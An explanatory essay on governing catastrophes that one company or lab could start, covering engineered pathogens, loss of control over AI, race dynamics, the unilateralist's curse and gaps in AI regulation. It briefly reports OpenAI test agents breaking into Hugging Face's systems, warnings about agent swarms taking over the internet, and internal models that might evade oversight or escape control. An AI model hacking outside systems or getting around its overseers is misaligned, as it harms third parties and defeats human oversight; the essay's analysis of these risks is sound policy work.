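# Governing catastrophic risks that a single company or research lab could set in motion

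## Which catastrophes could one company or lab set in motion?

A single-actor risk is the risk of a catastrophe that one company or laboratory could set in motion without anyone else's agreement. The two main examples are a pandemic caused by an engineered pathogen and a loss of human control over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In both cases, a private organisation can own the equipment, employ the people and make the decision, while nearly everyone who would be harmed lives elsewhere and has no say.

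Writers set different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines it as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. A survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, which Axios covered in *Behind the Curtain*, used a threshold of one million deaths or $100 billion in damage. The 272 researchers who answered it put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities cause such an event by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to reduce the risk. For biology, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* (80,000 Hours) cites a forecasting tournament in which different groups' median estimates ranged from 4% to 10% for the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of the world's population by 2100. These estimates are opinions about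 unprecedented events, and they include attacks by states and terrorists, so the chance of a catastrophe that begins with one lab's own act must be smaller.

Climate change is a different kind of problem because no single emitter has much effect on it. The planet would keep warming even if the largest oil company closed. One person's decision can start a nuclear war, but that person leads a government. Nine states hold nuclear weapons, no company can buy one, and rival governments have monitored each other's arsenals for decades. The AI column below is the most speculative because nobody has seen the event it describes.

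| | Climate change | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | Loss of control over advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many must act | Billions of emitters | One government | One laboratory or small group | One company |
| Who holds the means | Everyone who burns fuel or clears land | Nine states | Many public and private laboratories | A handful of companies |
| Warning | Decades | Minutes after a launch, though often days or weeks of crisis first | Perhaps weeks, during which the pathogen spreads | Unknown: smaller incidents might give some, a sudden failure none |
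| Can the harm be reversed? | Only over centuries | Cities can recover over decades | The outbreak may end, but nobody can recall the pathogen | Unknown, and harder once copies run outside the company |

A risk is single-actor if one company or lab can set the catastrophe in motion without anyone else's consent, even if other people then spread the harm. If a laboratory lets a virus escape, for example, travellers and families may go on to infect millions of people.

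### What the labs and companies do

In biology, the most concern is about gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is harmless, such as the work that produced bacteria that make human insulin. The dangerous kind makes a pathogen more harmful, more transmissible or harder to counter. Scientists usually do it to learn which natural strains to fear, or to prepare vaccines. 80,000 Hours notes that such experiments with influenza suggested that selection in the laboratory could give the virus more dangerous properties.

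The AI counterpart is the frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers first train the model by having computers adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, until it performs well on a vast body of data. They learn much of what it can do only by testing it during and after training. Next, the company's own staff usually use the model for programming or research, often before the public can use it. This stage is called internal deployment. The company then releases the model, either as an online service that it can switch off or as a file of weights that anyone can download and nobody can take back. A model can do harm before it is released, although newspapers and regulators pay most attention to the release.

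### Three routes from one organisation to mass harm

Chin observes that writers on AI often sort risks by intent, into accidents and misuse. But a company or lab could also cause a catastrophe by doing exactly what it planned, in good faith, after misjudging the danger. So there are three routes to consider: an accident inside the organisation, misuse or theft of what it makes, and a deliberate decision whose danger it misjudges.

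The 1977 influenza strain probably came from an accident. It mostly sickened young people, and its genes appeared not to have changed since 1950, which 80,000 Hours says is consistent with an origin in a faulty vaccine trial. The closest AI incident so far was small by comparison. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Misuse and theft require an outsider or a disgruntled insider. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to news outlets and two US senators, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. A private lab that keeps dangerous material faces the same risk from its own staff. At an AI company, a customer may use the model to plan an attack, or a thief may copy the weights and remove the safeguards.

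Research towards "mirror bacteria" is the clearest example of a misjudged decision, and researchers caught the mistake themselves. Most of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, as gloves do, and all known organisms use right-handed DNA and left-handed building blocks for proteins. Some biologists had been working towards bacteria with all of these molecules reversed. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, many of whom had taken part in that work, warned that such bacteria might slip past the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would have few natural predators. Nobody can make one yet, though 80,000 Hours thinks it might become possible in less than a decade. If the group had not reconsidered the risks, a laboratory could have gone ahead with all its safety paperwork complete. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it let a new model run much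 of its research because the model had behaved well in tests that missed a problem. Chin's list of commonly discussed AI catastrophes includes both sudden and gradual loss of control.

Different routes to catastrophe need different remedies. Better locks and staff vetting help against theft, but not against a misjudged decision by people who have access and believe the work is safe. Opinions differ on which route is most worrying. 80,000 Hours thinks a disastrous accident is more likely than a mass attack, but guesses that deliberate misuse is the greater danger overall, because an attacker can choose the worst pathogen and the worst place to release it. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told Axios for *A convergence of biological risks* that he worries most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme.

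All three routes involve what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity. A lab that studies a dangerous virus gets the publications and grants, and a company that trains a frontier model gets the revenue, but everyone shares the risk of a disaster. Externalities can also be good. A vaccine protects many people who never paid for the research, which is one reason why simply forbidding the work would also deprive the public of benefits.

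Governments usually deal with harmful externalities in one of two ways. After-harm regulation waits for damage and then imposes fines, compensation or prison. It works tolerably well for a factory that pollutes a river, because the factory pays, the river recovers and the penalty deters other factories. Before-harm regulation applies while an activity is being planned or carried out, through licences, inspections or a duty to report. There is a clear reason to act before a catastrophe, since a court may have no way to make good a million deaths. But the regulator then has to act on evidence about something that has not happened, and will sometimes stop work that would have done no harm.

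### Where biology and AI meet

The two main examples overlap, since an AI product might help somebody else make a pathogen. The AI company could then set a biological catastrophe in motion without doing any lab work itself. Axios reports that in mid-2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and senior figures at Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter that warned of AI-derived bioweapons and called for more safeguards.

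Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, score well on written tests of biology. The best public evidence on whether they help beginners do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that biologists use as a tool. The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) off. The staff who judged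 the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Because so few people succeeded, the estimate of AI's effect is imprecise. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances to about a quarter or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few successes had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had expected far more participants to finish.

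There were signs that AI helped with parts of the work. In cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. In an analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though the interval again included no effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

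*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models how much a real gain from AI would increase the risk of an attack. Righetti, who is also one of the trial's authors, built the model before the trial's results came out. He estimates that if AI let an extra 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters reviewed the model and arrived at similar or somewhat lower figures.

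The trial gives no sign that mid-2025 models had reached that point, but it does not quite rule it out. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6% by the top of the confidence interval gives about 17%, a gain of some 10 percentage points. However, the participants had an equipped laboratory and simplified, separate tasks, while a real attacker would have to find the materials and join the steps together. The models are also now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case for frontier models.

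We can learn little about trained scientists from a trial of novices, because trained scientists can tell a good suggestion from a bad one. In August 2026 Axios reported that Stanford researchers had used AI to create new viruses that infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. This took a lot of manual laboratory work and is still many steps from creating a virus that infects people. But a skilled lab with a powerful model does not have a beginner's difficulties, and it could take any of the three routes described above.

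### Private solar geoengineering

Besides biology and AI, the class includes solar geoengineering. Since 2022 a US start-up called Make Sunsets has been releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons in the stratosphere, where it reflects a little sunlight, and selling "cooling credits" to fund the launches. Mexico, where the first launches took place, announced in January 2023 that it would ban such experiments, and the company moved to Nevada and California (Poulin, 2026, *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*). In April 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) demanded information about its activities. According to the EPA's *Government Action* page, Congress has passed no law solely about solar geoengineering, and the agency was still reviewing whether it had any power to stop the launches. Federal law clearly requires a report to the weather agency ten days in advance. Tennessee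 and Florida have banned deployment within their borders. In December 2026 Green Prophet's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026) reported that the company was still in business, with about $527,000 in cash and no public federal order against it. A better-funded rival, the Israeli-American firm Stardust Solutions, has raised $75 million for reflective particles of its own design. Its chief executive promised in Heatmap News's *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that the company will not deploy them until governments authorise it. *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* (Hiar, 2026) describes how Stardust has also published its own safety principles, with few official ones in place.

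So far these firms have shown that a company can easily start solar geoengineering without permission, but they provide much less evidence that one could do enough to cool the planet. Make Sunsets had released about 0.1 tons of sulphur dioxide by May 2025. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by some 0.3 °C, according to the EPA's figures. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, calculate that cooling the Earth by 1 °C by mid-century would take a hundred or more specially built aircraft. Only about ten states could produce such a fleet, and the aerospace companies that would build it depend too heavily on their home governments to act against them. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, are less sure that states will keep control, because many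 small balloons could perhaps replace the aircraft, and private groups or individuals could launch them.

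## Why would a well-meaning lab take a risk that society would refuse?

A lab that calculates carefully can still take far too large a risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose an experiment would earn a biotech company $100 million but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a pandemic that would cost the world $10 trillion. The expected loss is the cost multiplied by its probability, or $1 billion, so society would refuse unless the experiment also brought other people benefits worth more than $900 million. But a company worth $500 million cannot lose more than that, however large the damages. Its own expected loss is only $50,000, so it goes ahead.

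The same gap affects how much the company spends on safety. Equipment that halved the chance of a pandemic would be worth $500 million to the world and $25,000 to the company. A company that considers only its own finances would not buy it for $1 million. Conscience, reputation and the fear of catching the disease narrow the gap in practice, but they would have to be very strong to close it.

Frontier AI companies have a further reason to undercount the risk, which Gan calls the hazard externality in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). A catastrophe at one company would ruin its competitors too, but a company that speeds up counts only the added danger to itself. If the companies decided jointly, they would count the whole industry's losses but still leave out the losses to everyone else.

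Many scientists and founders care about other people. If a lab gave a stranger's life the same weight as its own profits, the externality would disappear, but the lab could still be wrong about the danger. Such errors matter more when several labs could each go ahead alone.

### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group in which everyone wants only the common good and any member can carry out a project without the others. Each member estimates the project's value and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The estimates contain random errors and are as likely to be too low as too high. If the project is harmful, it will still happen if just one member overestimates its value by enough.

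Suppose a project's true value is −1, and each lab's estimate of that value has an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation 1. A lab goes ahead only if its error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. If five labs could do the project, the chance that all five judge correctly is 0.84^5, or 42%, so at least one goes ahead 58% of the time. With ten labs, the figure is 82%. In general, if each of N labs has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

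No lab in this example is greedy or biased, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and the highest of ten estimates is likely to be further above the truth than the highest of two. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

For five labs together to pose the same 16% risk as a single lab, each lab's own chance of going ahead has to fall to about 3.4%. Each lab would then go ahead only if its estimate were above about 0.83, instead of above zero. This extra caution does surprisingly little to stop good projects, because only one of the five labs has to clear the higher threshold. The table uses the same model to compare this rule with some alternatives for five labs.

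| Who decides | Chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead | Chance that a project worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab whose estimate is above 0 | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Any lab whose estimate is above 0.83 | 16% | 98.5% |
| One lab chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of the five | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

These figures hold only if the labs' errors are independent. Real labs read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often run the same safety tests, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all five made identical errors, the 58% would fall to 16%, the same as for one lab. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of labs, it would be about 41%. But shared errors make a vote less useful, since a majority may have made the same mistake. The biologists who worked towards mirror bacteria before 2024 had this problem, because for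 years few people in the field had seen the danger.

The synthesis of horsepox is a real case in which one team's judgment was enough for the work to go ahead. Horsepox is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. A small team under the virologist David Evans at the University of Alberta made infectious horsepox virus from pieces of synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a new smallpox vaccine, backed the work. Evans told a World Health Organization (WHO) committee about it in November 2016, after the team had made the virus. Noyce, Evans and Lederman, who was the chief executive of Tonix, published the work in the journal PLOS ONE in January 2018.

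Critics of the horsepox synthesis worried mainly about smallpox, because the work suggested that someone could recreate that virus too. They also thought existing vaccines were adequate. Evans's defenders could answer that biologists had long expected such a synthesis to be possible, and that governments needed to plan for it. Nobody has traced any harm to the work, but the knowledge could not be withdrawn once the paper was published. Other poxvirus laboratories had the skills to do the synthesis and had not done it, though it is hard to know how many thought it unwise and how many just had no reason to try. Tonix also hoped to sell a product, so the case combines the unilateralist's curse with an ordinary externality.

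### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" and describe several ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often.

The simplest remedy is for labs to share their data and reasoning, which may or may not settle their disagreement about a project. Sometimes, though, labs do not know who else is considering the project. In biology, the information itself can be dangerous, as it was with horsepox.

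A lab can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what it would believe about the project if it knew that every other lab was less optimistic. A sensible bidder lowers a bid in the same way to allow for the winner's curse. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, when projects are as likely to be good as bad and their values also follow a bell curve, the best threshold is 0.54 for two labs and 1 for four. These thresholds are stricter than the rule in the table because they are set to give the best average result over all possible projects, while the table's 0.83 only holds the risk from one particular bad project at 16%. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few real decisions come with such precise numbers, but the correction is clearly towards more caution.

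Under the last approach, a lab gives up deciding alone, even if its opinion of the project doesn't change. It might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote among those able to act, or imagine how such a vote would go if a real one is impractical. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although the group would then be bound by that person's mistakes. Deferring to national law works less well when labs operate in many countries, because the country most optimistic about the project will probably allow it.

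Bostrom and colleagues leave open the harder question of who should vote. A vote among the labs that can do an experiment excludes the millions of people the experiment might kill, as well as any lab that decided the work was wrong and never built the capacity to do it. A vote among the leading AI companies could correct one company's unusual optimism, but not an externality that all of them share.

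### Dissenters, institutions and vetoes

Historical cases are the most awkward evidence against the principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, although most of the people with access to them presumably thought that leaking was wrong. If he had imagined a vote among his colleagues and followed the result, he would not have leaked them. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admitted that their principle might also have required Galileo to obey the Church, and called this embarrassing.

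*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the point much further. Its other examples include Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, the physician Ignaz Semmelweis and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm. The post argues that people who break with their group already risk losing funding, friends or promotion, and in some countries their freedom, and that most people conform without being forced to. It concludes that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress, so people who want to stop a project should have to show what specific harm it would do.

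Bostrom and colleagues suggest several reasons why the good done by past dissenters may not support acting alone now. We may remember the dissenters who were right and forget those who were wrong, such as Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 and started a plague of them. Past societies may also have been so deferential that some extra unilateral action did them good. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so a bias toward acting alone could do more harm than it did in Galileo's day. The 2013 draft adds that humanity may have been lucky, because the many individual bets on science were perhaps one large bet that it happened to win.

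The historical objection works well against a principle that covers all of life, but much less well against one that covers only possible catastrophes. Schindler and Tubman mostly risked their own lives to save other people, and Semmelweis asked doctors to wash their hands. Petrov is an odd example here, because he declined to pass on an alarm that might have led to a nuclear war. None of them exposed millions of strangers to a new danger. The post makes an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but says that people there already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The horsepox case suggests that this is too optimistic, because virologists understood very well what smallpox could do, and a team with a public-health purpose still went ahead.

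Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the drug will face years of trials before it reaches patients, and many of those trials are designed to catch side effects. A market likewise gains from entrepreneurs who try ideas that most people think are worthless. Such institutions make good use of individual error. Armstrong thinks they offer much less protection against rare disasters, in badly regulated fields, and with new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. He also gives the example of gain-of-function research on influenza. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, checks that science had developed for ordinary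 experiments.

Giving everyone a veto produces the opposite error. In the table's last row, five labs that must all agree will almost never start a harmful project, but they block a good one 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can stop a resolution. When gains and losses are similar in size, a majority vote does better than a veto. A veto may be worth having, even though it blocks many good projects, when the possible loss is a pandemic and the gain is a journal article, but it would be a bad rule for a vaccine that could end a pandemic already under way.

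### What competition adds

Competition can lead a lab to take a risk even when it recognises that the risk is too high, because it expects a rival to take the risk anyway.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team gets 0 from a disaster. If the AI succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. When e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

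In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so its expected gain is εse/µ. The cut also adds a risk of disaster when the team would have won anyway. The expected loss from this is ε/n, because each team wins equally often. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1.

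If µ, which measures how much skill matters in the race, is 1 and enmity is at its maximum, two teams choose a safety level of one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance drops to zero for two teams and to 60% for five. A larger µ also lowers the risk, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little from cutting corners. These figures illustrate how the factors interact and are not estimates of the actual chance of an AI disaster.

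Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. When µ = 1, the chance of disaster for two teams with maximum enmity rises from 50% to 67% if they can see each other's capabilities. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut safety.

The teams choose their safety only once, however, so none can slow down and see whether a rival does the same. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other over time. Each can stop for good, and when the danger is high compared with the profit from going on, each prefers to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster strikes. They always do so if each has too little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Seeing how close a rival is can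 therefore encourage a firm to cut corners, but seeing that the rival has stopped makes it easier for the firm to stop too. At middling levels of trust, though, learning quickly that a rival has stopped can backfire, because a firm that expects to find out quickly may wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and start again while safety research catches up. Firms always race when the risk is low, may do either when it is moderate, and hold back when it is high. The risk is judged low or high relative to the firm's own future profits, which are all it stands to lose in the model. A risk that the public would find appalling could therefore still be too small to slow the firms down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result, in which players race however large the catastrophe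 might be, because coming second is so bad for a player that waiting has little value. Which model is closer to the truth depends a lot on whether a company that slows down can expect its rivals to follow.

Gan estimates the size of these effects by modeling three labs racing through a period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the labs race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule that best serves the three labs together, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Competition explains 65% of that difference in risk, averaged over two ways of separating it from the hazard externality. Its share is 44% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. The starting figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition at whatever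 level would make labs race that fast, so the model cannot be used to measure how strong competition really is. It is more useful for examining what happens when one lab slows down alone. In the model, that lab's rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule.

### What AI executives said about pacing

In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh recount that he said "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. This is close to the race models' assumption that each company would rather they all slowed down, but none wants to slow down alone.

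In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study the dangerous behaviour in real models. When people proposed a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

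His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The limits on speed would depend on other companies agreeing to them and, in part, on governments removing legal obstacles.

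That division fits the models. Letting evaluators in barely reduces a company's lead and helps rivals trust one another, while slowing down alone could lose the company its lead. The replies followed the same pattern. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk of xAI endorsed the call, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, holding capabilities back would make matters worse, because the longer a company's best work stays hidden, the bigger the lead it can build before anyone responds and the more tempting it is to cheat.

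Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis also expressed support for a slowdown, while President Trump rejected one. Later in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord does not limit speed, and Gan concludes that it would not change the incentive to race.

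Public statements are weak evidence of what companies will do. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, and that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a possible stock-market listing while xAI was raising billions to build faster. Critics of pacing suspect that the established companies want rules that keep newcomers out. However, some companies paused particular work in 2026 to their own disadvantage, which the simplest race models would not predict.

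*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incentive missing from the models, a "race to the top". Recruits choose Anthropic for some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, which then adopt it. Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the trade is worthwhile, since a company can influence its rivals' practices from second place and the practices are still far from adequate. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access that the companies promised.

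In the same essay, Amodei calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. One reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which in the race model means very high enmity towards at least one competitor. Another is his belief that Anthropic can build AI safely, though he says the company would stop if it came to think otherwise. Other companies may believe just as sincerely that they can build it safely. The unilateralist's curse applies to all of them, so the company most optimistic about its own safeguards will be the last to stop.

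### When biologists held back

Scientists have sometimes agreed to pause risky research. In 1974 biologists had just learned to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some feared that bacteria carrying the new combinations might spread disease. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg, who had already postponed an experiment of his own, published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. The moratorium held until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter containment for the riskier ones, and to keep deferring a few. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as a case where a group overcame the unilateralist's curse by creating a new procedure for deciding together.

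Several conditions made the 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments easier. Few laboratories could do the work, and their scientists mostly knew one another. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so no company had a product to protect. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research and in 1976 turned the recommendations of the 1975 Asilomar conference into conditions for its grants, which gave the scientists' agreement some force. The pause also had an obvious end, and a lab that joined it lost about seven months. Biologists later relaxed many of the rules when the feared accidents did not happen. However, the people at Asilomar were judging their own field, and they left deliberate weapons largely off the agenda.

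The restraint on mirror bacteria since December 2024 has some of the same advantages. The 38 scientists who published the warning in Science asked that nobody create such bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell, signed the warning and gave up the goal. Her field could do this without losing much, because no one was close to succeeding and chemists can make many useful mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell. The scientists also broadly agreed about the danger once they had examined it together, which removed the disagreement that causes the curse. They have found it harder to agree on which work to rule out, for instance whether anyone should build a mirror-image ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. The agreement will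 be harder to maintain if the technology gets cheaper and more labs come close to making a mirror cell.

The horsepox synthesis had few of these advantages. It was already feasible, a company wanted the result, and the team did not need other poxvirus researchers to agree before it began. AI companies are in a similar position on a much larger scale. They already sell the technology that worries them, and customers pay for the same improvements that increase the danger. Like the biologists of 1974, they have the advantage that only a handful of organisations work at the frontier, so an agreement would need few signatures. But on Gan's analysis, a pledge to slow down would achieve little unless it bound all of them.

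## Why is it hard for a government to oversee a private lab?

A pledge that bound every AI company would probably need governments to enforce it. Governments already supervise some dangerous private work closely. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, where they have live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed plans before starting a trial. Oversight of private biology labs and AI companies is much patchier.

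### What brings a lab under a rule

A rule applies only when something triggers it. Lawmakers choose triggers so that a school laboratory or a small start-up does not have to meet requirements meant for people who handle Ebola or train frontier models. But every trigger leaves some dangerous work uncovered, and a lab may do that work without intending to avoid the law.

| What triggers the rule | Example | What it misses |
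|---|---|---|
| Public funding | US policy on dangerous gain-of-function research, which has worked mainly through conditions on federal grants | Research that a company or private donor pays for |
| A listed pathogen | US rules on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever pays for the work | Pathogens that are not on the list, and organisms that do not exist yet, such as mirror bacteria |
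| A sale or release | FDA rules on medical tests; a 2025 federal bill that would stop AI developers from releasing models unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme | A lab with no product, or an AI model that stays inside the company |
| Computation used in training | California's AI law SB 53, which starts at 10^26 operations | Dangerous models that need less computation, such as some that specialise in biology |
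| Revenue | Extra duties under SB 53 for developers that earn more than $500 million a year | A well-funded company that has nothing to sell yet |
| Location | New York's RAISE Act, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | Models with no link to New York |

A biology company that spends its own money, works with unlisted organisms and sells nothing may face few binding federal rules on what it can make.

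Lawmakers could define the trigger by the danger itself, such as any experiment likely to produce a pandemic pathogen. Each lab would then have to decide whether its own experiment qualified, and the most optimistic labs would be the most likely to decide that it did not. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has this problem. Kwon and Casper note that a company must reassess a model when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that a change has seriously weakened its earlier safety argument, and the company decides whether it has such grounds. Many small changes could add up to a big one without ever prompting a new assessment.

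### AI models that stay inside the company

The release trigger matters most for AI, because it misses internal deployment, a company's use of its own models. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before the public launch, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research. More recently, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Even then, only a small group of cybersecurity partners received it, because Anthropic thought a general release would help attackers.

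An internal model can be riskier than the version the public gets. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and a model that helps with programming may have access to the company's code and computers, perhaps including the systems that train its successor. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have weaker incentives to make internal models safe, because safety is partly a way to attract customers. They also expect companies to keep some of their best models to themselves, both to automate their own research and to prevent competitors from learning from the models. They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because companies publish little about what they do internally.

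A model could escape control, or an employee could steal it, before the company releases it. A rule that applies only from release would not cover either case. Such a rule is reasonable if the main worry is misuse by the public, since a company can vet its employees more easily than millions of users.

Some laws now explicitly cover internal use. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must describe how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a confidential summary of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is almost identical on these points.

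Both laws leave companies a lot of discretion. Developers are supposed to review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines the word. Delaney and colleagues add that a company must follow its own risk management plan, but that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers anyone who trains a model with enough computation, but puts its heavier duties only on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. Stix and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a start-up whose only planned product is an AI far more capable than people. If it keeps to that plan, it could do years of frontier research without becoming a large developer.

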